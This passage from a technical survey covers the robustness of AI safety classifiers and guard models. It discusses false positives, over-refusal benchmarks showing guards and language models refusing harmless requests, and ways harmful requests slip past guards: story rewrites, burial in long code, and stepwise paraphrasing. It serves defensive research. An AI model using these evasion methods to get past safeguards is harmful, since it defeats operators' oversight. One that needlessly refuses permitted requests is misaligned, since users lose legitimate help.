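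Cunningham and colleagues later reduced refusals and computation further, with a system that refused 0.05% of production traffic and needed 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation. Much of the reduction came from the system's design rather than its training data. A lightweight first check reads the language model's internal activity and sends only suspicious exchanges to a full classifier.

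## Benign messages blocked by mistake

Training on rewritten harmful messages can raise a classifier's recall, but it can also make the classifier flag more harmless messages. Harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones in ordinary traffic, so even a small rise in the false positive rate can outweigh the benefit of the extra recall.

### Errors in a million messages

Suppose that 0.1% of a million messages are harmful, and that a classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful messages and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in eleven is right. If $\pi$ is the share of messages that are harmful, the share of flags that are right is

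$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{recall}}{\pi\cdot\text{recall}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

With a false positive rate of 0.1% and the same recall, the classifier flags 999 harmless messages, and about half of its flags are right. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for nine in ten flags to be right. Raising the threshold to reach that rate would also lower recall.

If robust training raises a classifier's recall from 95% to 99% and its false positive rate from 1% to 2%, then in a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, the classifier catches 40 more harmful messages and blocks 9,990 more harmless ones. That is about 250 more harmless messages blocked for each additional harmful message caught.

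A second check on flagged messages can reduce the number of benign ones blocked by mistake. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and can send flagged text to a slower guard that reasons about it. The detector flagged 0.215% of responses to everyday instructions. The slower guard had to read only those, and it cut the share blocked to 0.056%. It does not receive harmful text that the detector misses, so it cannot raise recall.

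### Moving one class or both

Worst-case training on harmful examples alone pushes the boundary toward harmless text. In a hypothetical classifier, the raw scores for each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless messages average −2 and harmful ones average 2. The threshold that minimizes the sum of the two error rates is 0, halfway between the averages.

If an adversary lowers every harmful score by 1, the harmful average falls to 1 and the best threshold moves to −0.5. If training also allows harmless scores to rise, the threshold moves back up. With radii $\varepsilon_h$ for harmful and $\varepsilon_b$ for harmless messages, the best threshold is $(\varepsilon_b-\varepsilon_h)/2$.

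| Harmful radius | Harmless radius | Threshold | Unaltered harmless messages flagged | Harmful messages missed when lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 4.5% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

With equal radii, the threshold is the same as in ordinary training, so the robustness gained by moving only the harmful messages disappears. A real classifier can do better because training can change what it measures as well as the threshold. Disguising the harmless training prompts too, as Qi and colleagues did for DARWIN-Guard, trains the classifier to disregard the disguise.

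Attackers have no reason to get harmless messages blocked, but ordinary users often write in ways that resemble an attack. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes needless refusals by language models to harmless requests framed as role-play or hypotheticals. An 8-billion-parameter model refused such requests 17.5% of the time.

Xie, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, give each class its own transport ball. If $Q_h$ and $Q_b$ are the harmful and harmless training examples, their problem, applied to a safety classifier, is

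$$\min_{\text{classifier}}\;\max_{\substack{W_1(P_h,Q_h)\le\varepsilon_h\\ W_1(P_b,Q_b)\le\varepsilon_b}}\Big\{P_h(\text{pass})+P_b(\text{flag})\Big\}.$$

The adversary tries to make the two distributions overlap as much as possible. Suppose there is one harmful text and one harmless text, a distance of 1 apart, and the radius is 0.3 for the harmful distribution and 0.1 for the harmless one. The adversary can then move 30% of the harmful probability onto the harmless text and 10% of the harmless probability onto the harmful text. As a result, the best classifier misses 30% of harmful messages and flags 10% of harmless ones.

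Xie and colleagues designed the method for small samples, where the radii allow for gaps in the data. A safety developer could instead set the radius for harmful messages according to how much attackers reword them, and the radius for harmless messages according to how much ordinary users' wording varies. In Sinha and colleagues' algorithm, this would mean a smaller penalty for moving harmful examples than for moving harmless ones.

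In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) certify robustness only for the class that attackers want to disguise. Their score is a convex function of a suitable representation of the input, so it never falls below its tangent. If a malicious file scores 2 and the slope there is 0.5, an attacker must move its representation at least 4 units to bring the score down to 0.

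The certified radius is easy to inflate. Adding 1 to every score can raise it from 4 to 6, but a harmless file that scored −0.5 then scores 0.5, and the classifier flags it. As the added amount grows, the classifier eventually flags everything, and its certified radius increases without limit. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore compare classifiers at the threshold where accuracy is equal on both classes. A chatbot operator would need to compare them at a much lower false positive rate than that threshold is likely to give.

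### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Some researchers argue that robust training must reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs, an argument usually traced to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They reason that ordinary training combines many weak clues, which an adversary can cancel with small changes to the input.

For example, a classifier might use one strong clue and 16 weak ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. The strong clue averages 1.5 for harmful messages and −1.5 for harmless ones, while each weak clue averages 0.5 and −0.5. An adversary can shift every clue by 0.5 toward the other class, which makes the weak clues useless.

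| Classifier | Errors on unaltered messages | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all 17 clues, weighted by strength | 0.6% | 27.4% |
| Uses only the strong clue | 6.7% | 15.9% |

Neither classifier is better on both measures. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes that the developer knows the distributions exactly.

Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, study this conflict for an adversary limited by $W_2$ distance, also assuming unlimited data. For linear classifiers and bell-shaped classes, they find that the conflict depends on how the ground cost measures change. The conflict vanishes if the cost is straight-line distance and the clues are independent with equal variance. The most that a move of a given length can shift the score is then the same however the classifier weights its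 clues, so weak clues are no easier to attack. In the example, by contrast, shifting all 17 clues at once counted as no larger a change than shifting one. Rewording may be closer to the example, since a single paraphrase can change many word choices.

Mehrabi and colleagues also fitted two-layer networks with a random first layer to a numerical function. Wider networks had lower error both with and without an adversary, but the trade-off between the two errors remained.

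These results assume a restricted kind of model, so they don't prove that every safety classifier faces such a conflict. A model that extracts better clues might improve on both measures. If the classes are far enough apart compared with the radius, a sufficiently flexible classifier can correctly classify everything within the radius of every example. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) notes that typical radii are often much smaller than the distance between classes. With text, though, Koomullil found that the nearest change of meaning was often closer than the farthest paraphrase, so this condition may fail for many short prompts.

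Another reply is that much of the observed trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from having too little data. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with and without additional unlabeled images. The extra images raised accuracy on unaltered test images from 82.13% to 90.16%, and accuracy under attack from 51.65% to 58.72%. A trade-off may still exist at these higher accuracies, but the classifier trained without the extra images had room to improve on both measures.

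A developer can also set a different radius for each training example. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) gives images near the decision boundary a smaller radius, because a larger one would include images of another class. This improved the balance between accuracy and robustness on three image datasets. For a safety classifier, a harmful prompt that would become harmless if one word changed could get a small radius, while one that states its harmful purpose in several ways could get a larger one.

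There is encouraging evidence that better training data can reduce needless refusals by language models. WARDEN's training sharply reduced some models' performance on harmless queries, but *FalseReject* (2025) reports that training models to stop refusing harmless prompts slightly lowered the success of several jailbreak methods. The choice of harmless examples matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces needless refusals to harmless phrases that appear in harmful training prompts. Building harmless training prompts from those phrases reduced the refusals, whereas adding ordinary instructions to one version of Llama 2's training sharply increased them. The same approach may work for classifiers, since Karne's matched rewrites removed a similar kind of false alarm.

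### Over-refusal benchmarks for guard models

Over-refusal benchmarks, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, measure how often a model rejects harmless requests that look harmful. *PGuard* reports results on both, as well as on Alpaca (everyday instructions) and WildChat (real chatbot conversations). The table gives the percentage of requests flagged.

| Guard model | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
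|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 12.88 | 7.71 | 0.43 | 13.02 |
| WildGuard 7B | 1.07 | 8.64 | 0.62 | 5.47 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 3.82 | 8.72 | 0.55 | 14.98 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 7.65 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 10.32 |
| PGuard, built on Qwen3-8B | 10.06 | 2.18 | 0.24 | 7.43 |

No single benchmark is enough to choose a guard. WildGuard had the fewest false alarms on XSTest but the most on Alpaca. YuFeng-XGuard flagged almost nothing on OR-Bench but a tenth of WildChat. Some WildChat users may have made harmful requests, so the WildChat figures probably overstate the false alarms. The results for Qwen3Guard reflect a strict setting that counts controversial content as unsafe.

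Results on the same benchmark also vary between studies. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), 35% of 400 OR-Bench prompts went unanswered when an 8-billion-parameter guard protected a language model. The second figure includes the language model's own refusals, and the samples may have differed in difficulty. The same study found that false refusals accumulate when an operator combines safeguards. On 100 other harmless prompts, each of six safeguards led to at most 39 refusals, but 56 of the prompts drew a refusal with at least one safeguard.

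ShieldGemma's results are especially inconsistent. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards and found that ShieldGemma wrongly blocked safe content much more often than it missed harmful content. Yet it raised no false alarms in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which used harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. Another guard, Granite, flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three, which suggests it relied partly on the words themselves.

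### A detector as a hypothesis test

A developer can also set the threshold to limit false positives directly. Conformal calibration does this by comparing a new message's score with scores from a held-out set of harmless messages. With 999 held-out messages and a target of 1%, the classifier flags a new message only if at most nine of them score as high or higher. If the new message is harmless and comes from the same source, the chance of a false flag is at most 1%, even if the classifier is poor.

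*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to reduce false alarms in phishing detection. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the false positive rate fell from 4% to 0.8%, but recall also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 2% of 10,000 emails were phishing, false alarms would fall from 392 to about 78, and the classifier would catch about 175 phishing emails instead of about 188.

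Calibration works less well for reasoning guards because their scores cluster at the extremes. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1, and limiting its false positive rate to 1% cut its recall to about a tenth of its previous level.

A classifier can meet a limit on its average false positive rate and still flag a harmless request in some wordings but not others. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026) addresses this by comparing prompts with paraphrases. The null hypothesis is that the prompt is benign, and flagging the prompt rejects that hypothesis, so a false positive is a Type I error.

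For a prompt $x$ with benign paraphrases $x_1,\dots,x_m$, a permutation p-value based on rank is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{m+1}.$$

If one of 19 paraphrases scores at least as high as the original, $p=2/20=0.1$. The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the original and its paraphrases is equally likely. The original is then equally likely to have any rank, so flagging prompts with $p\le0.1$ wrongly flags at most 10% of benign ones, regardless of which classifier is used. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes permutation tests in general as tests of exchangeability.

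The number of paraphrases, $m$, limits how strict the test can be. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$, so a 0.1% false positive rate would require at least 999 paraphrases of every prompt.

Punjabi audited Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI's moderation service, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4 on 150 benign prompts from XSTest and a difficult part of OR-Bench. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of benign paraphrases. These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the benchmarks consist of prompts that are likely to be flagged.

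The p-values were also far from uniform. Punjabi measured this by the largest gap between the observed share of p-values at or below a given level and the share expected under exchangeability. The gap ranged from 0.13 to 0.28. A gap of 0.2 could mean that half of the p-values were at or below 0.3 when only 30% should have been.

This counts against the exchangeability assumption as well as the classifiers. If a prompt and its paraphrases were exchangeable, the ranks of their scores would be uniform for any classifier, apart from ties. But XSTest prompts deliberately use alarming words, and a paraphrase may replace "kill" with "stop", so the original may tend to score higher. The guarantee would then fail for the kind of prompt where it matters most. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses exchangeability more safely by comparing repeated outputs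 from two prompts. If the prompts produce the same distribution of outputs, independent draws from them are exchangeable.

Punjabi then recalibrated the classifiers with a separate threshold for each prompt. False positive rates on benign prompts were then 11–23%, up to 7.7 times lower than before. The lowest rate before recalibration was 5%, so recalibration seems to have made at least one classifier worse on this measure. Detection rates on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

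Llama Guard 4 kept the 42% detection rate, while the other four fell to between 10% and 14%. Those four therefore flagged harmful prompts at most 3 percentage points more often than benign ones. Punjabi uses the difference to separate classifiers that have learned to ignore rewording from those that have not. But a threshold set from a prompt's own paraphrases can also penalize a good classifier. A harmful prompt's paraphrases are usually harmful too, so if a classifier correctly scores them all at 0.95, the original does not rank unusually high among them and the test does not flag it.

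## Attacks unlike anything in the training data

Training against a transport ball prepares a classifier for future messages only if their distribution lies inside the ball. Light rewordings of known requests may keep the distribution inside, but a new attack family (a group of attacks that disguise harmful requests by the same general method) may move it outside. Even if the distribution lies inside the ball, the classifier can have a low average error rate and still miss every attack from a rare family.

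### How far a new family moves the distribution

Suppose that a new family makes up a share $\alpha$ of traffic, and that each of its texts lies at least a distance $D$ from every training example. Any plan that turns the training distribution $P$ into the traffic distribution $Q$ has to move a share $\alpha$ of the probability onto the new family, and all of that probability travels at least $D$. Moving the rest costs zero or more, so

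$$W_1(P,Q)\;\ge\;\alpha D.$$

If $D=3$ and the family makes up 20% of traffic, the distance is at least 0.6. A ball of radius 0.3 then excludes $Q$, and the guarantee doesn't apply. If the family makes up only 1%, the minimum distance is 0.03, so $Q$ may lie well inside the ball. Higher orders are stricter, because $W_p(P,Q)\ge\alpha^{1/p}D$. With the same radius, the order-2 ball can contain $Q$ only if the family's share is at most 1%, and the order-infinity ball excludes $Q$ at any positive share.

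A developer could enlarge the ball, but the radius would have to be at least 3 to cover an attacker who sends only the new family. In the earlier example of ten harmful prompts, an average budget of 1.3 is enough to get every prompt past the classifier. With a radius of 3, most classifiers would have a worst-case error rate near 100%, so minimizing that rate would do little to separate better classifiers from worse ones. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) describes the same problem for data with outliers, where a radius large enough to reach them also admits many unlikely distributions and makes the model too conservative. A radius chosen to cover sampling error doesn't help either, since it shrinks as the training set grows.

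Even if a rare attack family fits inside the ball, training may never produce an example of it, because the adversary uses its budget where each unit raises the loss most. If a light rewording that evades the classifier takes 0.3 units and a move to the new family takes 3, the same budget produces ten times as many errors through light rewordings. The adversary would try the new family only after it ran out of errors that take less budget, and only if its search could generate such texts.

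Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, study a related problem, in which someone has arbitrarily corrupted a small share of the training data. A few distant examples can greatly distort the Wasserstein distance, so they use a version that first discards the share of probability mass that adds most to the transport cost. Discarding distant examples makes sense when they are junk, but in moderation data the first few examples of a new attack would also be distant from the rest, and the developer would want to keep them.

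### Average error and rare families

Suppose that the traffic does lie inside the ball and that the developer has a valid guarantee of at most 5% errors. If a family makes up a share $\alpha$ of traffic, the most that a bound $b$ on the average error rate can guarantee about that family is

$$\text{error rate on the family}\;\le\;\frac{b}{\alpha}.$$

With $b=5\%$ and $\alpha=1\%$, the right side is 500%, so the classifier can miss every message in the family and still satisfy the guarantee. The average error rate would have to be at most 0.1% to ensure that the classifier misses at most 10% of them.

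An attacker who discovers a family of attacks that the classifier misses can send only messages from that family. All of them get through, while the average error rate the operator measures hardly changes. Harmful messages are rare in ordinary traffic, so it is better to measure errors on harmful messages alone. Even then, missing every message in a family that makes up 1% of harmful messages adds only one percentage point to the error rate.

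*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware detector trained on three months of files and tested on each later month. Families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught 70% to 96% of these files, depending on the month, and 97% to 99% of malware from known families. Yet the chance that a malicious file scored higher than a harmless one never fell below 99.86%. When new families make up only 1.3% of malware, catching 70% of them instead of 98% lowers the overall detection rate by less than half a percentage point.

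Monitoring the overall distribution of messages can miss this kind of change for the same reason. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for updating toxicity classifiers, is based on the observation that coded abuse or attacks on one group can increase while the text as a whole changes only modestly. It therefore monitors changes in particular kinds of harmful content as well as in the overall distribution.

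### Guard models on newly written prompts

Published tests of guard models mostly use public prompts, which developers may also have used for training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The new prompts mostly placed requests in a plausible setting, such as research or corporate security. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones.

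Harmless prompts made up about 38% of the public set and 7% of the new one, so a guard that passes nearly everything would lose accuracy on the new set even if it recognized harm equally well in both. Young's totals can be used to roughly separate this effect from any change in how well the guards recognized harm. The last two columns of the table give estimates of the share of harmful prompts that each guard flagged, with ranges that cover every possible result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

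| Guard model | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful public prompts flagged | Harmful new prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

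Qwen3Guard's decline is real by this measure. It flagged most of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones. Llama Guard 3's 26-point decline comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts, since it flagged few harmful prompts in either set.

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalize. Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest gap, at 6.5 points, but it flagged only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and judged only 66% of harmless prompts correctly. A small gap is useful only alongside good performance, because a guard that flagged prompts at random would have no gap.

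The new set is also small. Young gives it a margin of error of 8.2 points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop, but several categories contain only ten prompts. Young wrote the prompts for the study and acknowledges a possible bias toward styles expected to succeed. Some of the labels are debatable. One example of a new attack is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which many people would consider an ordinary question. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard that allows this question is not necessarily wrong.

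Contamination, meaning that test prompts or close copies were in the training data, could explain part of Qwen3Guard's result. Young says that the study can't prove this, because overfitting to the style of public prompts would produce the same pattern. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. On a measure that combines precision and recall, a detector called protectai-v2 scored 1.0 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and 0 on one that was new to it. But protectai-v2 detects prompt injection, and the second benchmark consisted of requests from JailbreakBench. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that the same detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and none of the plainly worded harmful requests. Its score of 0 may therefore come mostly from the difference in task.

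### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin avoided having to write new prompts by leaving one dataset at a time out of training and testing on it. The classifiers were linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a language model's internal activity. They had to separate malicious from harmless prompts in a collection of 105,000 from 18 datasets. With ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, a malicious prompt scored higher than a harmless one 99.6% of the time. When the test dataset was left out of training, this fell to 91.2%. Probes on three other language models lost 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

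Much of the apparent accuracy may come from recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could do well by learning that company emails are harmless and that a certain style of role-play is malicious. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset from the same internal activity was right 89% of the time.

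Holding out a dataset is also a weaker test when a similar one stays in training. The probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench when each was held out alone, for an average of about 71% across both. When both were held out, the average fell to 45%. The two datasets resemble each other, so training on one had partly prepared the probe for the other.

Fomin tried seven ways to close the gap, including giving small datasets more weight and balancing the types of attack. None improved accuracy on held-out datasets by more than 0.7 percentage points, and the reweighting methods slightly reduced it. One would expect this if the problem is missing examples, which reweighting can't supply. Fomin did not test training on rewritten prompts or against a transport adversary.

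### Broadening the training distribution

If the training data lack whole families of attack, another approach is to generate a wider range of attacks before searching for the worst change to each one. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) did this in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* for language models trained to refuse harmful requests. They did not train classifiers, but they separated two sources of error that also affect classifiers.

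Adversarial training is subject to two errors. First, a fixed training set covers too little of the distribution of harmful prompts. For example, a model trained to refuse requests in the present tense may answer the same requests when they are rephrased in the past tense. Second, the search around each training prompt may fail to find the worst change to that prompt. Most adversarial training for language models tries to reduce only the second error.

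Distributional adversarial training (DAT) uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. The diffusion model takes a harmful response and generates many prompts that might have led to it. DAT then applies CAT's search over embeddings to these prompts and trains the target model to refuse them.

They also prove a bound on the first error. Let $\mathcal R_{\text{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss over the real distribution of harmful prompts and responses, and $\mathcal R_{\text{diff}}$ the same average with the generator's prompts in place of the real ones. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

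$$\big|\mathcal R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-\mathcal R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\;\le\;2M\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the generator's prompts and the real prompts for a given harmful response, averaged over responses. It is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal. The proof is that moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from prompts with loss $-M$ to prompts with loss $M$ raises the average loss by $2M\varepsilon$, and no other move of that size changes it more.

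With $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two averages differ by at most 0.2. But nobody can measure $\varepsilon$, because the real distribution of harmful prompts is unknown. If some family makes up 10% of the real prompts for every response and the generator never produces it, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.1. The bound is also on an average, so it has the same weakness for rare families as a bound on error. Finally, it applies to the generator's full output, but training in the main experiments used only the 16 most effective of the 1,000 prompts generated for each harmful behavior.

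The researchers tested the models with five attacks on 100 harmful behaviors. The table shows how often two of the attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B, how often at least one of the five did, and how many XSTest prompts the model still answered.

| Training method | Random changes to characters and word order | Prompts from a diffusion model | At least one of five attacks | XSTest prompts answered |
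|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts, no change to embeddings | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT reduced the success rate of the best attack on each behavior to 36%, compared with 77% for MixAT, the next best method. On a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 18% and 75%. The fourth row shows that both parts of the method matter. Without the search over embeddings, the model resisted generated prompts, but random changes almost always succeeded against it. CAT, by contrast, resisted random changes but was vulnerable to generated prompts.

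The comparison with MixAT depends almost entirely on one attack, though. None of the other four succeeded against MixAT on more than 4% of behaviors, while two of them succeeded against DAT on 8%. The deciding attack takes its prompts from a diffusion model, as DAT does in training. The harmful behaviors in the test came from a different benchmark, so DAT did generalize to new requests. But the result doesn't show how well DAT would resist a family of attacks that its generator rarely produces.

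Both the number and the quality of the generated prompts mattered. Increasing the number of prompts per behavior from 1 to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. When Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues trained the model on the 16 least effective prompts instead, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, more often than with a single effective prompt.

The researchers set the radius of DAT's search over embeddings to infinity so that they had one fewer setting to tune. They limited the adversary only by the number of search steps, 20 for Llama and 40 for Qwen. The model therefore becomes robust to whatever the search reaches in that many steps, but nobody can state a distance within which it is safe.

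An unlimited radius is more reasonable for a language model than for a classifier that scores prompts. The training objective penalizes the language model for giving a harmful response, and the response stays harmful whatever prompt produced it. A prompt classifier judges the prompt itself, so if its adversary could turn a harmful prompt into any text while keeping the harmful label, training would teach the classifier to flag everything. A classifier that scores responses could avoid part of this problem only if the adversary left the harmful response intact.

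Although the language models became more robust, they answered fewer prompts on XSTest. The share answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4% for Llama and from 74.8% to 46.4% for Qwen. CAT and MixAT reduced Llama's share by about as much, so the wider range of training prompts was probably not the main cause.

### Shifts that deployed classifiers face

Google DeepMind encountered a large distribution shift when it built classifiers for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. But users can send prompts of up to about a million tokens, such as entire codebases. To test the probes, the researchers inserted short harmful requests into long stretches of code.

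The table shows error rates for several probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to act as a classifier. The "rewritten attacks" are requests that a language model worked into a story.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, long training prompts added | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
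| Attention probe, using the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens in a prompt, so a few harmful sentences can have little effect on the score when there are hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Using the highest token score instead prevents this, but it gives a harmless prompt more chances to trigger the probe. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold by chance, a prompt of a million tokens would have about a 63% chance of a false alarm. The windowed probe averages over ten tokens at a time and then takes the highest average, so a single stray token matters less.

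Adding a large body of code to a harmful request moves it an edit distance of hundreds of thousands, far beyond any useful radius. The windowed probe handled this change without training on long prompts, because its design limits how much the added text can dilute the score. Adding long prompts to the training data worked slightly better, but training then took 22 times the resources. A developer who can foresee the form of a change may therefore be able to design for it, even if it lies outside any reasonable ball.

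The windowed probe still missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, which have no such simple structure. DARWIN-Guard also remained weak against unfamiliar disguises, and some of the guards that Pinneri and Louizos trained remained weak on unfamiliar styles. Kramár and colleagues found that no classifier was best on every kind of test, and many of their results have wide margins of error.

A good result against one family of attacks is also weak evidence about another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, one automated attack succeeded in 3% of attempts against a system protected by an 8-billion-parameter guard, and another succeeded in 19%. The more successful attack tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the other, so greater effort doesn't explain the difference. Attackers who can study a defense and adapt to it usually get past it eventually. Cunningham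 and colleagues write that no defense is perfectly robust, although no tester got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions from their final system in more than 1,700 hours.

### Updating the classifier

Operators can also accept that new families of attacks will appear and try to respond quickly. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tests this on ten months of dated prompts. People labeled only the first month, and after that the detector retrained on its own predictions. It matched a detector trained on correct labels for the whole period. This suggests that most new jailbreaks in the collection resembled earlier ones closely enough for the detector to recognize them. If it had labeled an entirely new family as harmless, retraining would have reinforced the mistake.

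The same work therefore adds a monitor that doesn't rely on a prompt's resemblance to the training data. It separates the reusable part of a suspicious prompt from the particular request and checks whether that part causes a language model to produce harmful answers. This can reveal a new family of attacks however different it is from the training data, but only after someone has used it.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model that was updated six times in production. The system searches live traffic for new kinds of jailbreak and for harmful subjects that the guard doesn't cover. It then generates matched harmful and harmless examples and concentrates training on those the current guard misclassifies. Each update moves the center of the training distribution toward the new attacks, so a small ball around the new center can cover variations that were far outside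 the old one.

The classifier can also become outdated when the messages stay the same. A probe reads the internal activity of a particular language model, so an update to that model can change the probe's scores while the threshold stays fixed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) considers the simple check of running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many now reach the threshold. A ball around the training texts doesn't cover this change, because the update changes the model and not the texts.

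Another option is to learn what harmless messages look like and flag messages that differ. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector this way, without any jailbreaks. The detector compares a prompt's internal representation with those of known harmless prompts at each layer of a language model, and flags prompts whose nearest neighbors change in an unusual way from layer to layer. It can therefore catch a new attack that doesn't resemble an old one, as long as the language model processes the attack differently from harmless text.

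Across ten attacks on Llama 2 7B, the detector scored a jailbreak as more suspicious than a harmless prompt about 94% of the time on average. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, it caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged only 2% of harmless prompts containing alarming words. But all the jailbreaks started from requests in one benchmark, AdvBench. The harmless prompts came mainly from one collection of instructions, so unusual harmless messages in real traffic might cause more false alarms. Even a 5% false positive rate is too high for ordinary traffic without a second, more accurate check.

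## Harm spread over several messages or rewriting steps

An attacker can rewrite a harmful request repeatedly, so that each version is close to the last but the final version is far from the original. A larger radius can cover this kind of attack. An attacker can also divide a harmful task among several messages, none of which is harmful on its own. A larger radius can't cover that, because passing each message is the correct classification.

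### Small rewrites that add up

Suppose an attacker turns a request $x_0$ into $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$. If $d$ is a true distance, it obeys the triangle inequality:

$$d(x_0,x_3)\;\le\;d(x_0,x_1)+d(x_1,x_2)+d(x_2,x_3).$$

If each of three rewrites moves the text by 0.2, the final version can be up to 0.6 from the original, which is outside a radius of 0.5. It may also be closer, since a later rewrite can undo part of an earlier one. In a space with many dimensions, three moves in unrelated directions typically end about $0.2\times\sqrt3\approx0.35$ away. An attacker who keeps only the rewrites that lower the classifier's score is more likely to move in a consistent direction and end up near 0.6.

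The same arithmetic applies to whole distributions, because the Wasserstein distance is a metric (*A Probabilistic View on the Adapted Wasserstein Distance*, 2024). If traffic shifts by 0.2 a month, it can be 0.6 from the training distribution after three months.

Squared distance, which Sinha and colleagues use as a transport cost, does not obey the triangle inequality. Three moves of 0.2 in the same direction have squared distances of 0.04 each, or 0.12 in total, but a single move to the same place has a squared distance of 0.36. Cosine similarity has the same problem. After three rewrites, each with a similarity of 0.98 to the previous version, the text can have a similarity of only 0.82 to the original. A developer who generates training rewrites in several rounds should therefore compare each rewrite with the original and check that the harm remains.

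### Conversations as training examples

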